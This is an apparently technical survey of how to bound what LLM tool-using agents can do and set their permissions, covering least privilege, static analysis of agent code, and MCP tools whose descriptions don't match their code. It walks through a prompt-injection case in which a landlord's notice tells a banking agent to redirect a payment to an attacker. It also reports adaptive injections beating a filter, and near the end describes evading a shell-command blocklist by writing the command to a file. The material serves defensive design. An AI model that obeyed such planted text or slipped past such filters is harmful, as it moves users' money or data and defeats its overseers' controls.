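# Estimating what an LLM agent can do, and using the estimate to set its permissions

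## What is an agent's reachable action space?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with ordinary software. Some of the model's output consists of tool calls, each of which names a tool and gives its arguments. The software carries out these calls and returns the results to the model as text. Such agents book travel, edit code, answer email and move money. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which tool calls to permit, and that decision depends on an estimate, often unstated, of which calls the agent could make.

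Estimating what an agent can do means estimating its reachable action space, which is the set of all tool calls, with their arguments and effects, that some input could cause the agent to make. Nobody can list them all by trying inputs, because the possible inputs include every document, web page and message the agent might read, in every possible wording.

### From schema to executed call

The developer describes each tool to the model in a tool schema, which contains the tool's name, a sentence or two about its purpose, and the name and type of each parameter. The agent code (the ordinary program around the model) sends the schemas along with the user's message. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the rest of the cycle. The model returns a structured block containing a tool name and arguments. The agent code runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation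 and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call, usually a final answer. The model never runs anything itself, and it receives only the tool's schema and results, not its implementation.

A schema can constrain arguments, but mostly their form. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes a strict mode in which arguments reliably fit the declared schema, and a developer can also limit a parameter to a fixed list of values. Often these constraints rule out very little. For example, *ToolSafe* (2026) reproduces the schema of a simulated bank's payment tool, which allows any account and any sum. The recipient is a string described as an IBAN (the international format for account numbers), the amount is a number, and the subject and date are strings.

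Permissions apply after the model requests an action and before the action is executed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call this the tool invocation moment. They argue that each action should be authorized then, rather than through a broad credential that the agent receives at the start. Their reason is that the user who made the request, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be separate. A valid credential doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular call.

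A permission layer is software that allows or denies each proposed call before it runs. It works only if the call passes through the deployer's side before execution. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the model provider's own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the application receives a record of the call. For those tools, the deployer's main decision is whether to enable them in the first place.

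### The rent task

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents simulated environments for testing agents on untrusted data. Each environment has tools, a state that the tools read and change, a set of user tasks, and a set of injection tasks, which are goals for an attacker. Every user task comes with a reference sequence of calls that solves it and a function that checks whether the agent succeeded. Every injection task has a similar function that checks whether the attacker's goal was met. The banking environment has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which gives 144 pairs of a user task and an injection task.

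*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works through one of these pairings. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to match. The notice says the rent goes up by 100 next month. Standing order 7 on the account pays the rent, currently 1,100. The reference solution is therefore three calls: read the file, list the standing orders, and set order 7 to 1,200.

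The notice is also one of four places where the banking environment plants hostile text. Here the text is an instruction to redirect standing order 6, which pays for the user's Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. This kind of attack, in which the model follows instructions planted in data the agent reads, is called prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the weakness to LLMs operating directly on text, with no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a form of the confused deputy problem, an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

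Telling the agent to ignore the notice won't work, because the new amount appears nowhere else. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves open. In a fully specified task, the user gives both the action and its parameters. In a "param-open" task, the user names the action, and the agent takes the parameters from content it reads. In an "action-open" task, the agent takes the action itself from that content. The rent task is param-open, so the size of the payment legitimately depends on text that an attacker can write.

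What makes this a good running example is that the needed call and the hostile call use the same tool. One call updates order 7 with an amount of 1,200, and the other updates order 6 with a new recipient. A rule of the form "this agent may update standing orders" has to give both the same answer, so an estimate of what an agent can do is not much use here unless it covers arguments as well as tool names. (Looking at arguments doesn't settle everything either: some of the permission layers that Sharma and colleagues tested refused the rent update itself.)

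### Four sets of calls

It's easy to slide between four different sets of calls when talking about what an agent "can do".

The rent task needs the three calls in its reference solution. The first two can come in either order, since neither depends on the other. Sharma and colleagues count a balance check as excess on this task because the task never uses it, even though the check would be harmless. We know which calls the rent task needs because the benchmark's designers supplied the solution, but a deployed agent keeps getting new requests that have no reference solution.

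The calls seen in tests form another set. Suppose an agent adjusts the rent correctly in fifty test runs, checks the balance in a few of them, and never touches order 6. We know only that it didn't redirect the order in those fifty runs. Sharma and colleagues point out that the two figures such benchmarks usually report, the attack success rate and the share of tasks completed, describe runs that happened and don't cover calls that the software would have allowed but the agent didn't propose.

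An agent's reachable action space is the set of tool calls that some input could lead it to make, where the input includes the user's message and everything the tools return. The set includes rare calls, such as one that the model makes once in ten thousand runs.

The final set contains the calls that the code and credentials allow, meaning any call the agent code would execute and the bank would accept. It includes the redirect of order 6, a rent of 12,000, and a payment to any account number. The set is still limited. If the agent code registers no email tool, no wording of the notice can make the agent call one, and if the bank credential is read-only, the set includes no updates, whatever the schemas contain.

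For the imagined fifty runs, the sets look like this:

| Call | Task needs it | Seen in the tests | Some input could produce it | Code and credentials allow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set order 7 to 1,200 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Check the balance | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Send order 6 to the attacker | no | no | unknown | yes |
| Call an email tool (none registered) | no | no | no | no |

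If *O* is the set of observed calls, *R* the set of reachable calls and *A* the set of calls that the code and credentials allow, then *O* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *A*. *O* is therefore an inner bound on *R* that may leave out some reachable calls, and *A* is an outer bound that may include calls that never happen. The calls needed for the task have no fixed place in this chain, but they must be in *A* if the task is possible, and in *R* if the model can do it.

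A single run is enough to add a call to the inner bound, but removing a call from the outer bound requires an argument that covers every input. If the developer switches to a new model, the old observations no longer prove anything about the new agent, but an outer bound based only on code and credentials still holds.

The distance between *O* and *R* can be large even after careful testing. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against prompt injection, first with fixed hostile texts and then with texts that a second LLM kept revising, based only on whether earlier versions had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that screens what the agent reads, blocked all of the fixed texts for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised texts achieved the attacker's goal in 28.0% of cases. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the rate for a current one could be quite different. The point about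 the bounds holds regardless, because the hostile calls were reachable all along and the first round of tests recorded none.

### Least privilege, and two readings of it

The standard answer to how much a program should be permitted to do is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Two other principles on the list also matter for agents. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder favour this default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants access tends to fail by refusing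 it, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty rule that forbids access tends to fail by allowing it, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

For the rent task, the least set of privileges seems to be the three calls with their exact arguments. But "privilege" is ambiguous, as Miller and Shapiro pointed out in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). They use "permission" for what a program may do directly to the objects it has access to, and "authority" for every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the 1975 principle means least permission or least authority, and considered the difference enormous.

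Alan Karp gave an everyday example in a mailing-list discussion (Nicol, 2026, in *Permity*). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page, but the web server shows the file to anyone who visits. An analysis of permissions alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place to keep secrets.

Bank tools work the same way. The agent has permission to update a standing order once, but the bank's scheduler then pays the new recipient every month until somebody stops it. The payment tool also has a free-text subject field that the recipient receives with the money, so an agent with no messaging tool still has the authority to send a message to a stranger.

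Miller and Shapiro argue that authority depends on how programs behave as well as on how permissions are arranged, and this is the part of their argument that matters most for agents. They wrote that nobody can generally predict whether Bob will end up with access, but that a conservative bound can either reliably rule it out or leave it possible. The loosest bound is computed from the arrangement of permissions alone. Taking the behaviour of some of the programs into account gives a tighter bound, which they call partially behavioural. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds, using a small object-oriented calculus.

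An agent's credentials alone give the arrangement-only bound. Reading the agent's code as well tightens that bound. For example, the bank credential may allow closing the account, but the agent can't close it if it has no tool for that. The remaining behaviour is the model's, which is hard to rely on because an attacker can influence the model through anything it reads.

### Why neither bound makes a good permission by itself

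The test record gives only an inner bound on the set of actions an agent can reach. An agent that never redirected a standing order in testing may still be able to do so, so the record alone doesn't show that a rule against it is unnecessary. Similarly, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that flaws that open unwanted access paths in protection software go unnoticed because normal use rarely tries those paths.

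A more careful deployer turns the record into an allowlist and refuses everything else. This is much safer, but the result depends on how the list generalises. An entry that copies "set order 7 to 1,200" exactly will make the agent fail at the next rent increase, while one loosened to "update standing orders" will let the redirect through. If the injection worked in one of the recorded runs, the record, and therefore the allowlist, will also include the hostile call.

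Working only from the outer bound fails in a different way, because the bound includes both the redirect and the rent update and doesn't distinguish between them. Permitting everything possible would restrict nothing, while withdrawing every tool that could do harm would also remove the one that adjusts the rent. Miller and Shapiro describe a version of this problem in the older security literature. They wrote that for thirty years, formal work on authority had reasoned only from the arrangement of permissions, which amounts to assuming that every program is hostile. This assumption is safe, but it led to "proofs" that capability systems (where holding a reference to an object gives access to it) could not enforce some basic policies, such as revoking access. Programmers had in practice enforced those policies with small, well-understood programs.

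The outer bound becomes more useful when the developer shrinks it. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can both copy a file. `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. `cat`, with its input and output redirected, receives two files that are already open and needs no access to any others. The payment tool resembles `cp` because it accepts any account number as a string. OpenAI's guide recommends something closer to `cat`, which is to pass arguments the application already knows in code instead of making the model fill them in. A rent tool built this way would have order 7 fixed in the code and no recipient parameter. If the general update tool were also removed, no text in the notice could redirect order 6. The model would still have to take the amount from the notice, so a planted line giving the new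 rent as 12,000 could produce a call that is correct except for the amount.

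## What can analysis of an agent's code establish?

Reading an agent's code might establish an outer bound on its calls, which test runs can't do, because the code includes branches that no test took. Static analysis uses software to examine a program's text without running the program. Researchers used it to work out what ordinary programs could do long before LLM agents existed, but it relies on the code determining which call comes next, which is only partly true of agents.

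### The permissions of ordinary programs

A call graph has a node for each function in a program and an arrow from each function to every function it may call. If no chain of arrows leads from the program's starting point to the function that sends email, the program can't send email through that function. Data-flow analysis works out which variables, parameters and return values could carry a piece of data from one place to another. In taint analysis, a common form of this, the analyst labels data from some sources, such as a password file or a web page, and checks whether it can reach a sensitive destination, such as a network request or a shell command.

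Android phones provided a large trial of these methods. In early versions, an app declared the permissions it requested at installation, and the system checked them whenever the app called a protected system method. The permissions an app could use therefore follow from two lists: the system methods it may call and the permissions each method requires. Any other declared permission is unneeded.

The second list barely existed, as Google's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 methods. Felt, Chin and colleagues built the list by testing in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). They modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then generated test programs that ran 85% of the system's methods, and found 1,259 methods with checks. Their analyser, Stowaway, combined this map with a static analysis of each app to compute the maximum set of permissions the app might need.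 About a third of 940 apps had declared more permissions than that maximum, though usually not many more. The team reviewed 40 of the apps by hand and found that 39 of the 42 permissions Stowaway had flagged in them were unnecessary.

A year later, *PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) replaced the testing with an analysis of Android's own source code. PScout finds the permission checks, builds a call graph of the whole system, and traces back from each check to the methods that an app can call. For Android 2.2 it produced 17,218 pairs of a method and a permission, compared with 1,259 from Stowaway, and the larger set contained the smaller one. The two maps illustrate an inner and an outer bound, since every pair in Stowaway's map came with a run in which the check occurred, while many of PScout's pairs rested only on a path in the graph.

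The two maps gave similar results despite their difference in size. Only 467 of PScout's pairs involved documented methods, and apps rarely use the undocumented ones. In a collection of 1,260 apps, analysis with PScout's map found 543 declaring too many permissions, and analysis with Stowaway's map found 564.

### Why the analysis aims too high

No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, exactly which calls will happen, so an analyser will make mistakes, and its designer can only choose which kind. PScout includes a pair if some execution of the method requires the permission. When the code calls a method on an object whose class isn't known until the program runs, PScout adds an arrow to that method in every possible subclass, so some of the resulting paths are impossible in practice. Au and colleagues estimated that at most 20 (7%) of the 292 pairs their apps exercised were wrong.

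Designers accept such errors because the opposite kind is usually worse. If the estimate includes an impossible call, an unnecessary permission stays in place. If it leaves out a possible call, withdrawing the permission breaks the program or, when the estimate is used as a safety claim, the deployer wrongly believes that a danger is absent. An analysis that never leaves out a possible behaviour is called sound.

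Soundness is hard to achieve even for phone apps. Java programs can use reflection, calling a method by a name that the program assembles as text while it runs. Felt and colleagues found reflection in 61% of 900 apps, and in 12% of the apps Stowaway couldn't resolve some of these calls. An LLM's tool call works similarly, because the agent code receives a name as text and looks up the matching function in a table.

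### When a model chooses the calls

In a conventional program for adjusting rent payments, one line would read the notice and a later line would update the standing order. An analyst could tell from the code what order the calls come in and where each argument comes from. In an agent's loop, the code does not determine which tool is called next or what its arguments will be.

Often a software framework such as LangChain supplies the loop, so it isn't in the developer's own code. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that the loop typically continues for as long as the model's output requests another tool call, so the code may not fix the number of calls either. For an agent that makes payments, that number can matter as much as the amount of each payment. They searched 6,549 agent repositories for loops that could keep repeating costly actions without an effective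 limit, and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. Capping the number of turns is a simple fix for this part of the problem, and an analyser can check that the cap exists and covers the whole loop.

The choice of tool has no comparable fix. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email. The source code doesn't determine which of these actions the agents will take, so the paper's analyser includes every transfer that the program's structure permits.

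PScout faced a smaller version of this problem. Remote calls between Android processes all pass through a class called Binder, so a naive call graph would connect every caller to every receiver. PScout removed the false connections by reading interface files that specify which caller belongs to which receiver. Nothing equivalent exists for a model. All tool results enter the same context, and the next call may go to any registered tool, with any arguments that the schema and the tool's own checks accept. AgentDojo's banking agent has 11 tools, so the analysis must allow 121 ordered pairs of consecutive calls. The list of tool names is at least finite, which an analyst can't assume about the possible targets of some reflective calls.

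Ordinary program analysis assumes that the program is fixed before it runs. But Barke and Murali (2026) note in *Agents as Software* that an agent's behaviour depends on prompts, memories and workflows as well as source code, and that an agent may revise its plans, its instructions or the code it generates while it runs.

### ACaM on a two-tool agent

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt so far at analyzing an agent's code. It works out what the agent's tools can do from their Python source rather than from their descriptions, which sometimes don't match the code.

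Their running example is an agent with two tools. `get_news` takes a topic and returns headlines. It reads an access token for the news service from an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to the program), stores the token in a shared dictionary called `STATE`, and sends it to the news service with the query. `sync_prefs` takes no arguments and posts all of `STATE` to a server that stores the user's preferences. `STATE` also contains a language setting, presumably what the developer wanted to sync. If the model calls `get_news` and later `sync_prefs`, the preferences server receives the token for the news service, even though each tool looks harmless by itself.

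ACaM starts by dividing the program into components and conduits. The components are the two tools, the control loop, any helper functions, and a node for the LLM, which has no source code to analyse. ACaM recognises the tools by how a framework registers them, for instance with a `@tool` marker above a function. Conduits are the channels through which data enters or leaves a function. The four here are the environment variable, `STATE`, and the two network requests. Arrows show that `get_news` writes to `STATE` and `sync_prefs` reads from it.

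ACaM then gives each conduit a starting label on the scale PUBLIC ⊑ INTERNAL ⊑ SECRET. The environment variable starts as SECRET because its name indicates a credential. The network conduits start as PUBLIC because an outsider could control what arrives through them, and `STATE` starts as INTERNAL, the default for shared data. An LLM also proposes labels, but ACaM keeps the higher of the two, so the LLM can raise a label but not lower it.

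For every component, ACaM also creates a form with 19 core properties. Some cover data access, such as whether the component reads secrets or writes files. Others cover what it connects to or runs, such as outside servers, other programs or generated code. Others cover where secrets can go, and the last few cover effects on the model, such as whether outside content can enter the agent's memory. Nearly all the properties take the values yes, no or unknown, and start as unknown. ACaM also makes one LLM call over the whole agent to propose extra properties for patterns the fixed list doesn't cover. For this agent, the LLM proposes a "relay", meaning a secret that passes between tools through shared state.

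ACaM then runs the taint analysis, processing the component that writes to a conduit before those that read from it. `get_news` writes the token into `STATE`, which raises the label there from INTERNAL to SECRET, so ACaM records that `sync_prefs` reads a secret value. The real analysis labels each key of the dictionary separately, so the language setting doesn't become secret too. ACaM tracks untrusted data separately because, on a single scale, web text would have the lowest label, and mixing it with a secret would erase any record of where the text came from. This second track follows the news service's response, which could contain an injection, into the model's context.

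ACaM then fills in the forms. It locks the values that a component's own code establishes, such as the fact that `get_news` reads a secret. An LLM fills in the remaining values, one component at a time, and writes a condition instead of a value where the value depends on another component. The LLM judges that `get_news` doesn't leak the token, because the tool sends it only to the service that issued it. For `sync_prefs`, the answer depends on what the other tool has put into `STATE`, so the LLM writes a condition.

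| Property | After the LLM has filled the forms | Final value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `get_news` reads a secret | yes | yes |
| `get_news` may leak a secret | no | no |
| `get_news` takes part in a relay | no, unless `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | yes |
| `sync_prefs` reads a secret | no, unless `get_news` writes a secret to `STATE` | yes |
| `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | no, unless `get_news` writes a secret to `STATE` | yes |
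| `sync_prefs` takes part in a relay | no, unless `get_news` writes a secret to `STATE` | yes |

ACaM fills in the final column with a fixpoint computation, which repeats a set of updates until another round would change nothing. It checks each condition against the values settled so far. `get_news` writes a secret to `STATE`, so all three conditions on `sync_prefs` hold, which settles the relay property of `get_news`. The process must end because a settled value never changes. Any condition still open at the end becomes unknown.

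The result is a graph in which every conduit has a final label and every component has a completed form. Security questions can then be answered by searching this graph for paths, without an LLM. For example, a search for secrets that reach an outside server returns the path from the environment variable through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences server.

No line of the program calls the two tools in that order. ACaM reports the path anyway, because it assumes the model may call its tools in any order. Once a tool's output has tainted the model's context, ACaM treats every tool the model can reach as one that could receive tainted data. It also identifies functions that clean or validate data, but never lowers a label because of them. These overestimates are deliberate, like PScout's.

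The LLM's contributions can't overturn a fact that the static analysis has established, but they can still make the estimate too small. The LLM that reviews the list of conduits may reject some candidates as false positives, and the one that fills in the forms may write "no" where the code left the question open. The verdict on `get_news` is a judgement about purpose, since the token does leave the machine. Someone who wants a strict outer bound would ignore the verdict and use the underlying record that the token goes to the news service.

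### What the tests of ACaM found

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public repositories, averaging about six tools each. For the first test, they annotated the core properties of 24 agents by hand. Ten were unmodified, and 14 were variants with one or two hidden paths for leaking data, which the team had planted. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of reported values that are right) with recall (the share of true values that the system finds) and averages over the possible values.

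ACaM scored 0.983. Without its LLM it scored 0.934, and LLMs working from the source code alone scored 0.814, even though the team picked the best of 12 combinations of model and prompt for each agent. Most of ACaM's score therefore comes from its static analysis. The LLM helps mainly by finding capabilities that the fixed rules miss, raising recall from 0.936 to 0.991, so in practice it seems to enlarge the estimate more often than it shrinks it. But a recall of 0.991 is still short of the exact 1 that an outer bound needs. The results also varied between runs, with between 0.5% and 2% of property values changing when the team repeated the analysis.

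The second test was to reconstruct the planted leaks. The team broke each leak into seven facts, including the secret involved, the sequence of calls and the exit point, and gave half marks for partly correct answers. ACaM scored 0.980, and the better of two LLMs working alone scored 0.903. The LLMs usually identified the secret and the exit point but missed steps in between. They failed to give the full sequence in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. Of the two conventional analysers, Semgrep scored 0.265 and Pysa scored 0.342, or 0.225 when the team gave it a crude stand-in for the LLM.

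ACaM does well even without its LLM, so the low scores of Pysa and Semgrep aren't evidence against static analysis in general. Those two tools don't represent a model choosing among tools, so they can't follow the data past that point. The evaluation is also limited because the same team planted the leaks, annotated the agents and designed the analyser. The planted leaks resemble publicly disclosed ones, but leaks deliberately hidden in code by somebody else could be harder to detect.

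In the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 1,920 distinct vulnerable paths that a separate LLM check accepted. The team read the 123 most severe, which involved code execution or exposed credentials, and confirmed that all of them exist in the code. They also built working exploits for ten of the findings. Of the remaining paths, 1,692 were routes for indirect prompt injection. There are so many because almost any tool that reads outside text creates such a route. The rent agent has one too, from the landlord's notice through the model to the tool that updates standing orders, and an analyser would report it however well the model resists injections.

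The bigger limitation for setting permissions is that ACaM's core properties describe kinds of behaviour, such as contacting an outside server or writing to a database. They don't include the number of a standing order or the recipient of a payment, so they can't distinguish the rent update from the redirect of order 6. Santra and colleagues suggest that the graph could be used to generate minimal permission sets, but they haven't tested this.

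### Other analysers, and what they miss

AgentFlow covers far more programs in less depth. It builds a graph of a program's agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, and looks for paths by which text in a prompt could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. When Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 programs, it reported such paths in 238. They inspected 100 reports and found 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but ended somewhere fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query.

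They also inspected 100 agents that had sensitive tools but for which AgentFlow had reported nothing, and found that nine had a risk it had missed. This is the more worrying figure for an outer bound. The misses came mainly from custom wrappers around commands and from tools attached while the program runs. AgentFlow overestimates within the framework features it recognises, but its graph can omit code outside them.

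Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) is a fast scanner for use during development. It scans Python code as well as configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, where it flags settings such as overly broad file system access. On a benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities assembled by its developers, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. It follows data only within a single function, so it can lose track of a value passed through a helper function.

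*AgentLens* (2026) reports that Agent Audit found no vulnerabilities that passed validation in Langflow, a platform for building agents. According to the paper, this is because static tools can't determine whether the model would ever plan to call a vulnerable tool, or whether a guard would block the call at run time. This is a serious objection to using static analysis to find exploitable bugs. It is a weaker objection to using it to set an outer bound on what the agent can do, because when we don't know what the model will choose, the bound should include every choice.

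AgentSecGraph starts from individual operations. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, applied it to 67 repositories and found 23,866 operations that might be security-sensitive, such as running a command or writing a file. For 41% of them, it found evidence that outside input could influence the operation. Outside input could still influence the other 59%. The share was 84% for writing files and 2% for controlling a browser, probably because the analyser can trace some kinds of code better than others. Cui says that the analysis is local and isn't sound for the whole program. In a separate step, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours by experiment. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of existing guards or limits on use.

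Cui's introductory example points to a more useful kind of result. Three tools contain the same operation for running a shell command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command. In the second, the code first overwrites the input with a constant, so nothing the model writes can affect the command. The third checks the input against a list of allowed values.

The second tool resembles the rent tool with order 7 fixed in its code. Data-flow analysis could confirm that the order number always comes from a constant and that no model output reaches the recipient field. That result would hold for any model. A line that rejects amounts above 1,300 would also rule out a rent of 12,000. These outer bounds on arguments need only a few lines of analysable code. The analysis can establish this much because the developer has not left the decision to the model.

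### Where the code no longer sets the limit

Such a guarantee extends only as far as the analyser can follow the program, and there are common situations in which it can't.

Suppose a tool opens a file whose path it builds from a base folder and text supplied by the model. The analyser can't determine which file this will be. ACaM labels the contents INTERNAL because labelling every such read SECRET would produce many false alarms. Santra and colleagues acknowledge that the INTERNAL label can cause missed leaks. Felt and colleagues made the opposite choice in Stowaway. When it couldn't determine which operation an app performed on a protected database, it counted the permissions for every possible operation as ones the app might need. The same approach to files would treat the tool as able to open anything the agent's user account can open. This outer bound is valid, but it comes almost entirely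 from the operating system's file permissions rather than from the code.

A tool on somebody else's server leaves even less code to analyse. In AgentFlow's email example, the agent's source contains the server's name and address and a rule that each call needs approval, but the code that sends the email is elsewhere. ACaM excludes remote components from its scope for this reason. It marks unresolved constructs as unknown instead of safe, which is the right default, but "unknown" gives a deployer nothing to base a permission on. The server's operator could also change what the tool does without changing the agent's code. The deployer can therefore bound the tool's effects only by what the server could do with the data and credentials it receives or already has.

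ACaM also excludes obfuscated code and code that modifies itself after deployment. Its threat model is a tool with a harmless description and an undisguised implementation, which covers careless developers and some malicious ones. Someone who expects an audit can write code that defeats the analysis, and the deployer must then either reject the tool or contain it by other means.

Shell and code-execution tools are the most important case because coding agents depend on them and even perfectly readable code doesn't show what they will do. The whole implementation may be one line that runs whatever command the model supplies. An analyser will correctly report that the tool executes dynamic code, but it can determine little more because the command is itself a program that the model hasn't written yet. Stowaway had this problem on a small scale, where two of the three false warnings in its manual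 review came from apps that ran shell commands needing a permission, which the analysis of system methods had missed.

Adding a shell tool also undermines conclusions about the other tools. A banking agent may have no tool for closing accounts, but the model could now write its own request to the bank to close one if the shell can read the credential and connect to the network. Similarly, the fixed rent tool no longer protects order 6 if the model can bypass it. The outer bound is then whatever the user account, network rules and accessible credentials together allow. Code analysis won't supply this information. AgentSecGraph, for example, doesn't try to infer the identity an agent runs under or that identity's permissions.

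Android's designers faced a similar problem, since an app could skip the official library and contact the system services directly. According to Felt and colleagues, Android runs the permission checks it relies on in a separate system process, and the Linux kernel itself enforces a few permissions, including internet access. An app's own compiled code remains subject to both. A developer can contain an agent with a shell in the same way, by keeping the bank credential in a separate process that offers only the fixed rent operation. The agent can then run any shell command without obtaining the credential, as long as the operating system keeps the two processes apart. The code that needs analysing is again short and under the developer's control.

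## Do tools do only what they declare?

Many agents load tools written by others. A list of those tools shows what the agent can do only if each tool's code matches its description. Suppose the rent agent's file reader also sends a copy of every file to the company that made it. The agent would read the landlord's notice, as the task requires, and a permission layer would correctly allow the call, but the company would also receive a copy of the notice. The reachable action space includes the effects of calls, so it includes this upload even though the agent has no tool for uploading.

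### What the model and the user can see

Agents mostly get third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In MCP, the host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop. A server is a program that offers tools, and the host runs a client that connects to it. The client fetches the tool schemas from the server, and the host passes them to the model. When the model calls a tool, the client forwards the call to the server, which runs the function behind the tool, called its handler, and returns the result.

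As with any tool, the model doesn't see the handler's code. The server's developer writes the descriptions, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code.

The user often can't see the code either. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026. Of these, 49.7% existed only as remote services, compared with 42.6% of servers 39 days earlier. Most of the rest are packages that run on the user's machine. The user could read their source, but few people do that for everything they install. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, note that such servers typically run with broad system privileges and little isolation.

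MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These annotations would be a convenient basis for permissions, but they are optional and rest only on the developer's word. Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random from one package registry and managed to start 195 of them. Of the 2,766 tools those servers offered, 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so a survey of popular servers would understate how often annotations are missing.

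### Comparing descriptions with code

The most detailed measurement of the problem is *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from June 2026. It treats a tool as a pair of a description, meaning everything the model sees, and the code. With Φ for what the tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, a tool is inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed).

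The second condition works in one direction only. A description may mention an effect that never happens, but it may not leave out one that does. Shi and colleagues divide the mismatches into seven kinds, which they illustrate with a file search tool:

| Kind of mismatch | Description | What the code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well |
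| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Gives everyone full access to the folder |
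| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Uploads the search query |

The team took an existing collection of servers from several MCP marketplaces and kept those written in Python, the most common language. This left 2,214 servers with 19,200 tools, and 2,170 of those tools had no description. One likely cause is that the Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, so a developer who omits the comment publishes a tool without a description.

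Their checker, DCIChecker, collects each tool's handler, the helper functions it calls to a depth of three, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. An LLM compares this code with the tool's description using two prompts, one asking whether they agree and the other whether they conflict. If the answers differ, a third prompt decides. On a sample of real tools that the team checked by hand, asking only about agreement found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about conflict found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were wrong.

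DCIChecker flagged mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions and 9.93% of all tools. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one mismatch, and 183 accounted for 60% of the cases.

The true rate is probably a little higher. The hand-checked sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had reported and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the reports were wrong, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch. Shi and colleagues calculate from this sample that the checker finds 97% of mismatches, but passed tools make up a much larger share of the full collection than of the sample. If 2.5% of the roughly 15,100 passed tools have a mismatch, as in the sample, the checker missed nearly 380 and finds about 83%. The rate among tools with descriptions would then be around 13%, although this estimate is rough because it is based on only five missed mismatches.

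Many of these mismatches don't enlarge the action space. The most common kind is overclaiming (35.4% of cases), where the tool usually does less than described. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, which is just under 3% of those with descriptions. Tools with undeclared or misclaimed functions add to that number. Overclaiming is also dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. One currency exchange trading tool was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order directly. A deployer who relied on that description might well have left out their own approval step.

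In other cases, a tool described as echoing a message also included a secret key in its reply, and a PDF converter described as working locally uploaded the file to an outside service. Such mismatches need not be malicious. Some developers change the code without updating its description, and some describe features they haven't built yet.

Li and colleagues had reported a similar figure in February, finding substantial mismatches in about 13% of 10,240 servers. However, they compared the code mainly with each project's README and manifest files, not with the descriptions sent to the model. One of their examples is a stock-trading server whose documentation omits the functions for placing and cancelling orders. A function missing from the README could still appear in the server's tool list, which is available to both the model and a permission layer. Their figure therefore shows more about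 what users can learn before installing a server than about what its tool descriptions omit.

### Tools that do more together

Tools can also do more together than their separate descriptions suggest, as with the leaked token in ACaM's example. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool for writing files and another for running shell commands. The command tool blocks a list of dangerous commands, but it checks only the text of the command, not the contents of any file that the command runs. An agent can therefore write a blocked command into a file with the first tool and run that file with the second.

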